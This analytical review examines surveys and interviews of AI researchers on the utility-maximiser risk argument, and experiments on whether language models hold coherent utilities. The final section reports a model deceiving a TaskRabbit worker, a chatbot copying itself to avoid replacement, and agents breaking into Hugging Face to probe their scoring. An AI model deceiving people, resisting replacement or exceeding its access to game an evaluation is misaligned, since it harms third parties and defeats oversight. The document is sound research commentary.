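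AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Neither its summary, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, nor an account by the Hungarian news site Portfolio reports any answers to Russell's question. The closest result in Portfolio's account is that 46 per cent saw reason for substantial or extreme concern about a powerful AI with badly set goals. By comparison, 83 per cent were worried about false information, such as deepfakes.

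In answers to a direct question about human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, the median estimate of its probability rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent. Portfolio compares this with another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. The two results are compatible, because a person can put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent and still name something else, such as deepfakes, as their main concern.

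### Who answered, and what the wording did

Of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023, 15 per cent took part in the survey, and about 10 per cent took part in the fourth survey. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers unconcerned about AI risk may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently.

Non-response could affect the results a great deal. In 2023, 54 per cent of those who answered Russell's question put the problem in one of the top two categories. If only 30 per cent of non-respondents would have done so, then with a 15 per cent response rate the figure for everyone would be 0.15 × 54 + 0.85 × 30, or about 34 per cent.

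AI Impacts took some sensible precautions against selection bias. Its invitations described the survey only vaguely, so people could not easily decide whether to take part based on their views about extinction, and it offered everyone 50 dollars or a donation to charity. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This makes a large bias less likely but doesn't rule one out, because nobody knows the opinions of the people who did not reply.

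Portfolio reports that the fourth survey also probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its respondents. Researchers at those companies know the most about the newest systems.

*Scientific American* published an article in January 2024 that accused the survey of exaggerating apocalyptic risks. One complaint was that some questions told respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at everything. The question about long-run effects does include that assumption, but the questions about extinction produced no less alarming results without it. In 2025, Grace answered critics of the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, explaining that everyone who finished the survey was asked about extinction-like outcomes in two different questions.

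The effect of question wording on the answers is a bigger worry. In 2023 the combined forecast was an even chance that machines would beat humans at every *task* by 2047, but the date for an even chance that they could take over every *occupation* was 2116. The two milestones are nearly the same, yet the forecasts were almost 70 years apart, and Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap.

The extinction questions have a similar problem. The median answer was 5 per cent for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and 10 per cent for the probability that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI. The second event is one way the first could happen, so it cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, so they did not necessarily contradict themselves, but the difference suggests that the numbers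 are rough impressions.

A difference of a few percentage points on Russell's question is therefore also weak evidence. The question presented the case for the argument under a famous AI researcher's name and included no objections. An hour's discussion might have led some respondents to reject a well-written paragraph they had agreed with, or to accept one they had rejected.

### Ninety-seven conversations

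Vael Gates gave researchers more time to think by interviewing 97 of them in February and March 2022. Gates chose nearly all of them from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML the year before. Their median age was about 30, and 38 were PhD students.

Gates used the example of an AI chief executive whose owner tells it to maximise profit, not to exploit people and to avoid side effects, but nobody knows how to express such wishes mathematically. Gates then asked what the researcher thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems "will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended", and that this is dangerous.

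In the next part of the story, the AI notices that its plans fail when people shut it down. It needs their approval, so it writes them a one-page memo that leaves out some facts. Gates asked whether highly intelligent systems would have an incentive to avoid being shut down or limited, and whether this was dangerous. The example relies on the instrumental reasoning that Omohundro and Bostrom had described, not on a survival instinct.

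| Response | Argument about objectives | Argument about shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Called it valid at some point | 55 | 55 |
| Answered, but never called it valid | 40 | 36 |
| No answer recorded | 2 | 6 |
| Called it invalid at some point | 58 | 51 |

The first three rows add up to 97, but the last row overlaps with them. At least 18 people called the argument about objectives both valid and invalid in the same interview, and at least 15 did so for the argument about shutdown. The published analysis counts all of them as accepting the argument. If it had counted them as rejecting it, at most 37 people would have accepted the argument about objectives and at most 40 the argument about shutdown. The interviews therefore show a divided profession, with many people who could see both sides, rather than majority agreement.

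#### What they objected to

The commonest objections to the argument about objectives were these:

- Developers will solve such problems in the normal course of building AI.
- Humans have alignment problems too, which limits how much worse AI could make things.
- Companies will test their systems and catch mistakes before release.
- Nobody will design the objective in a way that causes the trouble.
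- Alignment does not need to be perfect.

Researchers who objected to the shutdown argument mostly said that designers would not choose an objective that led an AI to resist shutdown, or that humans or other AI systems would be watching. LeCun had made similar points to Russell in 2019. Most of these objections are predictions about how people will design, test and supervise AI. Few challenge the claim that a capable maximiser of an incomplete objective would do harm if someone built and ran it.

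The objection about human alignment problems is an exception, and it resembles Grace's point about corporations. Others accepted that there was a risk, but 17 were more worried about the misuse of AI and 11 thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous.

#### Differences between fields

For each argument, the next table shows the percentage of people in several fields who never called it valid, counting only those who answered. The fields are based on people's websites and Google Scholar profiles, and one person can appear in several rows.

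| Field | Argument about objectives | Argument about shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Language processing | 58% | 45% |
| Computer vision | 57% | 47% |
| Deep learning | 35% | 32% |
| Reinforcement learning | 30% | 42% |
| Near-term safety and related work | 18% | 29% |

The first column fits the idea that people who train agents find the argument natural while people who train image classifiers do not, but the second column does not. In the second, reinforcement learning researchers were more doubtful than deep learning researchers, even though they build the systems that might learn to avoid an off switch.

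The groups are also small, and the result depends on how one sorts people into them. Ten people worked in deep learning by their own description, and 55 per cent of them never accepted the argument about objectives. When people are sorted by their online profiles instead, the deep learning group has 25 members, of whom 35 per cent never accepted it.

People who expected AI to reach human level eventually were more likely to accept both arguments. Some of the disagreement may be about how capable AI will become, since people who think nobody will ever build human-level AI have little reason to agree that it would be dangerous.

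#### Weaknesses and after-effects

The method had serious faults, which the published analysis describes. Gates did not ask every question in every interview, and sometimes skipped one that seemed likely to frustrate the interviewee. One assistant did most of the sorting of answers into categories, knowing who had said what, and nobody checked all of the results. This matters most for ambiguous answers, and the overlap in the table suggests there were many.

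Five or six months later, Gates asked 86 of the participants whether the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Of the 82 who replied, 42 said yes, and 12 said it had led them to do something new in their work. Those who had called the argument about objectives valid were less likely to report a lasting effect than the others (45 per cent against about 60 per cent).

Thirteen people said in their interviews that they might like to work on the long-term problem, often only if someone gave them a specific research question or an incentive. None of them later reported doing anything new.

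### What researchers liked to read

Gates then worked with Collin Burns on a small trial, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* They gave about 28 randomly selected conference authors a set of introductions to AI safety and asked how much they liked each one, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was, on scales from 1 to 7. Combining the three scores gave this order:

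| Rank | Material | Place in the reading order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt, "More is Different for AI" | 2nd |
| 2 | Vael Gates, talk on researchers' views of AI | 6th |
| 3 | Sam Bowman, essay for language researchers | 1st, with Russell |
| 4 | John Schulman, "Frequent arguments about alignment" | 7th |
| 5 | Stuart Russell, "Of Myths and Moonshine" | 1st, with Bowman |
| 6 | Paul Christiano, talk on alignment research | 5th |
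| 7 | Ajeya Cotra, essay on deep learning | 4th |
| 8 | Joseph Carlsmith, talk on power-seeking AI | 3rd |

Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, argues in his essays that a change in quantity can produce a change in kind. A small lump of uranium does nothing remarkable, but enough of it packed together starts a nuclear reaction. Similarly, larger AI systems may behave in ways that nobody could have predicted from smaller ones.

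Steinhardt contrasts two ways of thinking about the risks. Engineers start from problems in existing systems and expect some of them to get worse, while philosophers think about the limit of very advanced systems and accept thought experiments that no present system could act out. He thinks machine learning researchers undervalue the philosophers' approach, and suggests using thought experiments as one guide to future systems, alongside present systems and human beings.

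His success is surprising, because the readers complained most often about philosophy and speculation. They also wanted to hear from AI researchers, asked for empirical evidence, and disliked an emphasis on fear and existential risk. They apparently did not mind a defence of thought experiments when it was written by a colleague and began with facts about their field.

Carlsmith's talk doesn't rely on utility functions, yet it did worse on all three questions than Russell's short text, which uses the old argument about optimising a function. A philosopher's 37-minute talk about existential risk was unlikely to appeal to this audience, whatever its logic.

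The order of the middle and top places means little. Steinhardt's essays averaged 5.7 for how much people liked them, and Gates's talk averaged 5.4. A forum reader calculated that a gap this large would arise by chance about 29 per cent of the time if people liked the two equally. That calculation treats the scores as coming from two separate groups, but the same people rated both, so a test comparing each person's two scores might give a different result.

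There are other reasons to be cautious about the results. Everybody received the materials in the same order, with the least popular item straight after the most popular one, so it may have suffered from the comparison. Participants could also see who had written each item, so a dislike of philosophical writing can't be separated from a preference for writers in their own profession. One of the people running the trial wrote one of the highest-ranked items.

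### Does knowing the theory make people worry?

Severin Field suspected that many sceptics had never encountered the argument. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), he surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. He used the language model Claude to extract the objections from 42 transcripts of Gates's interviews, then rewrote the nine leading ones as statements that people could agree or disagree with.

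Only 21 per cent of respondents said they knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, compared with 47 per cent for the alignment problem. For instrumental convergence, 63 per cent had never heard of the term or knew only the name. The paper's abstract says that just 21 per cent had heard of it, which does not match these results.

Field found that people who expected AI systems to remain tools without goals of their own tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". A second group expected self-preservation drives to emerge and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. This division resembles the one between Karnofsky and Yudkowsky in 2012.

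Respondents who were familiar with AI safety concepts tended to be more worried. Of those who knew about "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15 per cent thought people could always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggested that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with its premises.

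The evidence for this is weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, which accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so the worry may come first. Nearly a tenth of the sample were safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme in which Field did the study. They knew the terms and firmly rejected the idea of a reliable off switch, so they could have produced part of the correlation by themselves.

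Another of his results counts against the explanation. Just over half of respondents agreed that self-preservation and control drives would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, even though most barely knew the name for the idea. In Gates's interviews, too, people who had heard of AI alignment were only slightly more likely than others to accept the argument about objectives.

Field more directly tested the effect of reading by giving each person one of four texts at random: Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine", Bill Joy's essay on dangerous technologies, a passage from Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast of rapid AI progress, or a *WIRED* article that did not mention existential risk. People found Russell's the most plausible, but none of the texts changed their beliefs by a statistically significant amount. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so the study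 could have missed a modest effect. Still, the result makes it unlikely that a few minutes with Russell's argument would convert most sceptics.

### Persuasion and soundness

A reader of the Gates and Burns trial complained that it seemed to take the arguments for granted and test only how to package them. The reader found it suspicious that people who worry about AI gave so little credit to the judgement of knowledgeable researchers who don't. Another commenter answered that the two groups probably have different goals, and someone with selfish aims could rationally keep working on AI even if the risk were high. Different goals may explain why researchers choose other projects, but not why about 40 of the 97 interviewed would not call the arguments valid.

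The complaint is a fair criticism of the reading trial, which could not have shown that any text was right. Steinhardt's popularity is not evidence for his forecasts, and Carlsmith's low score is not evidence against his premises. This also applies to Field's texts, since people may be unmoved by a sound argument and easily persuaded by a bad one.

The surveys and interviews are evidence about whether the argument is sound only where researchers know something that other people don't. Anyone can check by logic, using the example of ten units of land, that an optimiser will neglect whatever its objective leaves out. But people who train models have useful experience of how often objectives go wrong, whether testing catches the mistakes and how easily engineers correct them. The objections about design and testing therefore deserve more weight than a general impression that the argument sounds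 like science fiction, though they still rest on experience with systems too weak to interfere with their own testing.

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers at universities and at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The most common worries were the concentration of power and rapid progress out of public view, neither of which requires an AI to be a utility maximiser.

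The academics in this group were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. The company researchers can see systems that nobody outside has used, which is a reason to take their view seriously, but they may also have joined the companies because they already expected AI to become very powerful.

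## Do language models behave like utility maximisers? Experiments from 2023

Starting in 2023, some researchers tested whether the behaviour of AI systems fits a single goal or utility function.

### Sohl-Dickstein's conjecture

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) noticed that most accounts of AI risk assume that a more intelligent machine will also be more coherent, pursuing one well-defined goal more consistently. He doubted this because humans are the cleverest animals and are also, in his words, "total hot messes". He proposed instead that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

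To test it, he recruited 14 scientists he knew, most of whom had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed 60 entities: machine learning models, animals and other organisms, well-known people, and institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence. None of them knew the hypothesis, and no one did both rankings. Within each group of entities, those that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

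These rankings are the opinions of a few people with similar backgrounds. The raters agreed fairly well about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, probably because the coherence question combined several ideas: how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how consistent its goals are, and how far it avoids undermining itself. A commenter under *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a later critique on LessWrong, pointed out that a thermostat does well on the first two because it has one simple goal, while Google has many projects that have little to do with each other. The rankings may therefore show only that intelligent things have complicated goals. Sohl-Dickstein himself raised the similar possibility that a crow is just as coherent as a sea anemone but people understand less of what it does.

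Even if the rule is correct, an incoherent machine can still be powerful. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its capability multiplied by the share of it that the agent applies coherently. A system with a capability of 100 that applies 30 per cent of it coherently, for an effectiveness of 30, is therefore more effective than one with a capability of 10 that applies 80 per cent, for an effectiveness of 8. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a reply to his post, argued that people should ask how much a system influences its environment instead of how coherent it is. Sohl-Dickstein expected incoherent machines to cause something more like industrial accidents than a takeover. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* misread him as arguing that powerful agents cannot harm weaker ones, and called this obviously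 wrong.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Sohl-Dickstein called his study a pilot and asked for experiments on AI systems themselves. Three years later he was at Anthropic and helped to run some. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same question at least 30 times and divided their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues defined "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. Variance is high when a model's answers differ from one attempt to the next, and bias is high when it makes the same mistake on every attempt. Error-incoherence runs from 0, when every error is consistent, to 1, when every error is inconsistent.

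Suppose a coding task has four automatic tests. A model's programs always pass three of them and pass the fourth on 60 per cent of attempts. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average squared distance from a perfect score is 0.10. Variance accounts for 0.06 of this and squared bias for 0.04, so the incoherence is 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.6. The table compares this model with two others that also always pass the first three tests.

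| Passes the fourth test | Total error | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% of attempts | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| 90% of attempts | 0.025 | 0.0225 | 0.9 |

The model in the last row performs best of the three but also scores as the most incoherent, because the measure reflects the mix of errors regardless of how many there are.

The experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, all available by the summer of 2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixed bugs in real software, and answered questions about AI risk, including how they would respond to being disconnected.

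The clearest result was that the longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more their errors varied between attempts. Harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median for that question were considerably more incoherent than shorter ones, although about as accurate. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 about disconnection, it gave a different answer on nearly every attempt. A maximiser with one fixed goal should answer consistently, because its reasons for accepting or resisting disconnection would be the same each time.

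The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy general-knowledge questions. They were slightly less coherent on the hardest questions, but that trend was noisy. In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

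Averaging several answers reduces the variance. With o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, and the bias did not change. An agent acting in the world can seldom average its actions. For example, it cannot average a payment it has already sent with payments it might have sent.

#### What the measure reveals about goals

Hägele and colleagues concluded that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, its failures will probably be inconsistent and serve no stable goal. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objected that they use "incoherent" in two senses. By their measure, a model that makes very few errors is almost completely incoherent if those errors are random, and a rock is perfectly coherent. The critique also argued that coherence stayed the same or improved with model size in most of the experiments. A system that hid its real goal would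 pass its tests apart from a few random slips, so it would look both incoherent and friendly.

One of the paper's authors replied that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The author also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment. In a later version of their blog post, Hägele and colleagues use the term "error incoherence" and say that its relationship with model intelligence is inconsistent.

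A commenter defended the paper by arguing that a competent system with the wrong goal should fail in the same way every time, as the maze agent in the earlier example does when it runs to the red chair. If models' failures vary instead, that is some evidence that they are confused rather than skilfully pursuing something else. The inference is reasonable, but the same commenter thought a well-calibrated version of the paper would have described its evidence about much more capable AI as extremely weak. Someone else noted that randomness can be good strategy. A perfect rock-paper-scissors player, for example, would choose at random against a clever opponent, and so would make different moves on different attempts.

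Other commenters thought the result about length was obvious because models make more mistakes on harder tasks, but more mistakes do not by themselves raise the variance share. In the table, a model that fails the fourth test more often has lower incoherence.

Hägele and colleagues also argued that incoherence should be expected in theory, because only an extremely small fraction of the ways a complex system could behave optimise a fixed objective. This resembles the counting of reward functions in Turner's theorems, but here it supports the sceptics. Both arguments have the same weakness, because training can reliably produce rare kinds of system, such as those that write grammatical English. Companies are now training models to stay on task for longer, which is one reason another commenter found the paper's premise ridiculous.

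The measure also leaves out the premise that matters most to the utility-maximiser argument, that the objective is incomplete. All the main tests had a known right answer, and Hägele and colleagues did not think their models had learned from badly chosen objectives. They wrote that where the training objective is wrong, they would expect that mistake to dominate as models improve and the other errors shrink. The boat that circled a lagoon for points is a small example, because more skill at steering would have made it better at circling.

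### Fitting a utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues had reported nearly the opposite trend in *Utility Engineering* (2025), a year before the Hot Mess paper. They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and required each model to reply with only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders, because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

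They then fitted a utility model to the choices. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random number drawn from a bell curve, with a mean μ and a variance σ² that can differ between outcomes. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the standard function for turning a distance on a bell curve into a probability. If the means are 1 apart and both variances are 1, the distance is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and the model predicts that x will win 76 per cent of the time. If another outcome z is a further 1 below y, x should beat z about 92 per cent of the time. A language model that usually chose x over y, y over z and z over x would not fit, whatever means and variances the researchers chose.

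Mazeika and colleagues found that a utility function fitted the choices of larger models better. For the largest models, fewer than 1 in 100 random sets of three outcomes produced a cycle, in which the model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Random preferences would produce a cycle in 1 set in 4. The fitted utilities were also better at predicting choices left out of the fitting when the models were larger. This partly answers the triviality objection, because these utilities had to predict new choices, while Shah's recipe describes behaviour after it has happened. They also concern outcomes in the world, unlike the utility function of the twitching robot.

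Some results came closer to the expected utility maximiser of the original argument:

- **Gambles.** A maximiser should value an even chance of two outcomes halfway between them. Larger models came nearer to this.
- **Means to an end.** Suppose one situation leads to a good result 70 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent of the time. If the good result is worth 1 and the bad one 0, the situations should be worth 0.7 and 0.2. The utilities of larger models fitted this pattern better, but the effect disappeared when the stated probabilities were unrealistic.
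- **Free answers.** When the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest ones named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.
- **Changes to their preferences.** Larger models were more averse to futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed.

The last result resembles what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted about goal preservation, although Mazeika and colleagues warned that it does not show models actively resisting such changes. Their results on power fit the old argument less well. They scored each outcome by how much power it would give an AI. Models moderately favoured non-coercive power, with no trend by size, while most of the larger models strongly disfavoured coercive power. This is encouraging, but a model may have learned which answers people approve of without learning to act on them.

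In the paper's most striking results, which came from comparing amounts, the fitted utilities implied that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They also implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If these results reflected stable values, developers would have accidentally built a model with a disturbing objective. Other researchers therefore tested whether models showed the same values when asked in a different way.

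### Preferences that change with the question

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, reported that the main findings of *Utility Engineering* did not replicate when a model could say it was indifferent. A forced choice can make a slight leaning look like a value. Suppose a model values ten lives in one country the same as ten in another, but picks the first country 60 per cent of the time when forced to choose. With variances of 1, the fitted mean utilities will be about 0.36 apart. If the model is allowed to answer "equal" and always does, the gap disappears.

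Khan and colleagues also gave five leading models survey questions on social issues and changed only the format, either by reversing the order of the answer options or by asking for a number instead of words. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries in surveys of people.

One of the *Utility Engineering* researchers later accepted in a forum discussion that the models do not contain a single utility function. Letting the models reason before they answered brought the exchange rates between lives much closer to one to one. This is a large concession about the most alarming numbers, since people would presumably let a model reason before it made an important decision.

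Other studies found similar instability. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeated an earlier test of moral dilemmas with several wordings. In one dilemma, the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing a group of people is to push someone off a footbridge. When the prompt described the scene, models that reason before answering approved of the push in 43 to 71 per cent of replies, far more often than with the original wording. The study concluded that moral tests with a single prompt are unreliable. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's deployment context changes which countries it favours.

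*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave models a values questionnaire and asked them to make decisions in described situations, using five wordings of each. Scores varied between wordings by 9.3 per cent on the questionnaire but by at most 2.5 per cent on the decisions. Asking a model to make decisions may therefore be a better way to measure its values than asking it to describe them, and unstable descriptions are weak evidence of unstable decisions.

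#### One ordering or several

Inconsistent choices could come from one set of preferences plus random noise, as the fitted utility model assumes. Chawla, Thompson and Young tested this on seven open models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026). The models compared every pair from lists of 50 items, in both orders and with four wordings. They judged which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should kill, which city was larger and which isotope had the longer half-life.

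The test uses a rule about noisy choices. If A beats B 70 per cent of the time and B beats C 80 per cent of the time, A should beat C at least 80 per cent of the time. In nearly every case, the models broke this rule more often than a single noisy ordering could explain, and the violations remained when Chawla and colleagues held the wording and order fixed. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

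The rule assumes that every item has the same amount of noise, but Mazeika and colleagues let the noise differ. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with a standard deviation of 3 for A and 0.5 for the others. A then beats B 63 per cent of the time, B beats C 92 per cent of the time, and A beats C only 74 per cent of the time. These results break the rule even though they come from a single set of utilities. Some of the violations may therefore be compatible with the model in *Utility Engineering*, but full circles like the one with the athlete are not.

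Chawla and colleagues suggested that a model switches between several consistent preference orderings. If it uses A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B a third of the time each, it will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Its overall preferences are then circular, although no single ordering is. They compared this to a parliament. The idea resembles Loosemore's proposal that many weak constraints should shape a machine's decisions instead of one goal.

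A mixture of orderings often predicted new choices better than a single one. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, the car dilemmas needed the equivalent of nearly five orderings, though in tests on artificial data the method became less reliable above four. For Gemma 4 31B, one ordering was enough for the dilemmas, but the jokes needed about three. The method also found several orderings in some models' answers about city populations, where there is only one correct ranking. Circular choices can therefore come from confusion about facts as well as from competing values.

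These results conflict less than they seem to with the high scores in *Utility Engineering*. A single utility function can predict most of a model's choices and still fail a strict test on the rest. In addition, Chawla and colleagues used relatively small models, and coherence in the earlier study rose with model size.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked language models how much a described person would pay for various things. If the person would pay 50 dollars for one item and 30 for another, they should also pay 20 to swap the second for the first. The models' answers were not consistent in this way, and no single utility function could summarise them faithfully. These are judgements about somebody else's preferences, so they are not direct evidence about the model's own. But an assistant that relied on them to shop or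 negotiate for someone would not be maximising any one version of that person's utility.

### Whether the preferences guide behaviour

Even a perfectly consistent ranking of outcomes would not make a system dangerous if the ranking did not affect what the system did. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) used the method from *Utility Engineering* to fit utilities to the choices of seven newer models. The utilities predicted an average of 94 per cent of the choices held back from the fitting, so this part of *Utility Engineering* replicated.

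Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate Chinese texts. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Other language models compared the two pieces of work without being told which was which. They chose the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which Zhou and Ackerman could not distinguish from chance.

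The models could have done better work, because a direct appeal to try hard produced the preferred version 77 per cent of the time. The promised outcome also mattered, since the work was worse when winning would fund something harmful than when there was no sponsor.

A maximiser might do its best for either outcome in the main test if effort has no downside for it and it values both outcomes at least a little, so the judges would see no difference. The effect of the appeal to try hard is harder to reconcile with maximisation. In that experiment, winning always paid for treatment at a children's hospital. A system trying to bring about that result would already have been writing as well as it could, so encouragement should have made little difference.

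Zhou and Ackerman concluded that coherent choices between described outcomes are not evidence that those outcomes motivate a model elsewhere. This is a serious problem for anyone who reads a list of fitted utilities as a list of goals. The result does not show that models have no goals, because a competition for an imaginary sponsor tests only one way a preference might affect behaviour. Training or a user's instructions could also give a model a goal that is not on a list of 500 outcomes.

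### Staged scenarios and the cases of 2026

Several well-known stories about AI systems that deceive people or resist shutdown come from scenarios that researchers wrote. Quanta Magazine's April 2026 essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* argues that these scenarios prompt the behaviour that researchers find. In one story, GPT-4 tricked a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle meant to keep out robots. According to the transcripts, researchers had told it to hire a human and had given it an account and a false name.

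In another experiment, a chatbot copied itself to a new server to avoid being replaced. The researchers had told it to promote renewable energy at all costs and that nothing else mattered. They had also given it an email that described the plan to replace it and how it might copy itself.

The essay is right that these cases do not show a machine developing a wish to survive. But the utility-maximiser argument does not need such a wish, because it treats self-protection as a means to a goal the system already has. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton made this argument when Quanta Magazine asked him whether Claude has a survival instinct. The renewable energy scenario does test whether a model will protect itself to achieve a goal, but it tests this poorly, because the researchers supplied the means as well as the goal and ruled out every competing concern. It shows what a model may do when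 told to care about only one thing, which few users tell it to do.

Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that intelligence does not work as the argument assumes, because a person sent to fetch coffee does not start gathering all the world's resources. But people have many other concerns, and the coffee robot in Russell's example had none. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo thought that caring about survival would require something like a living body that must maintain itself. That may be true, but a program that doesn't care in his sense can still predict that it will fetch no coffee if someone unplugs it. Mitchell also accepted that systems with access to people's bank accounts could do catastrophic damage even if they were only playing a role.

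In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating went beyond their assigned task and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation scored them. This supports the worry that capable systems will pursue a measure of success instead of what people wanted from them. It does not show that the agents had a stable utility function, because they would also have to pursue the same end when the task and the scoring were different.
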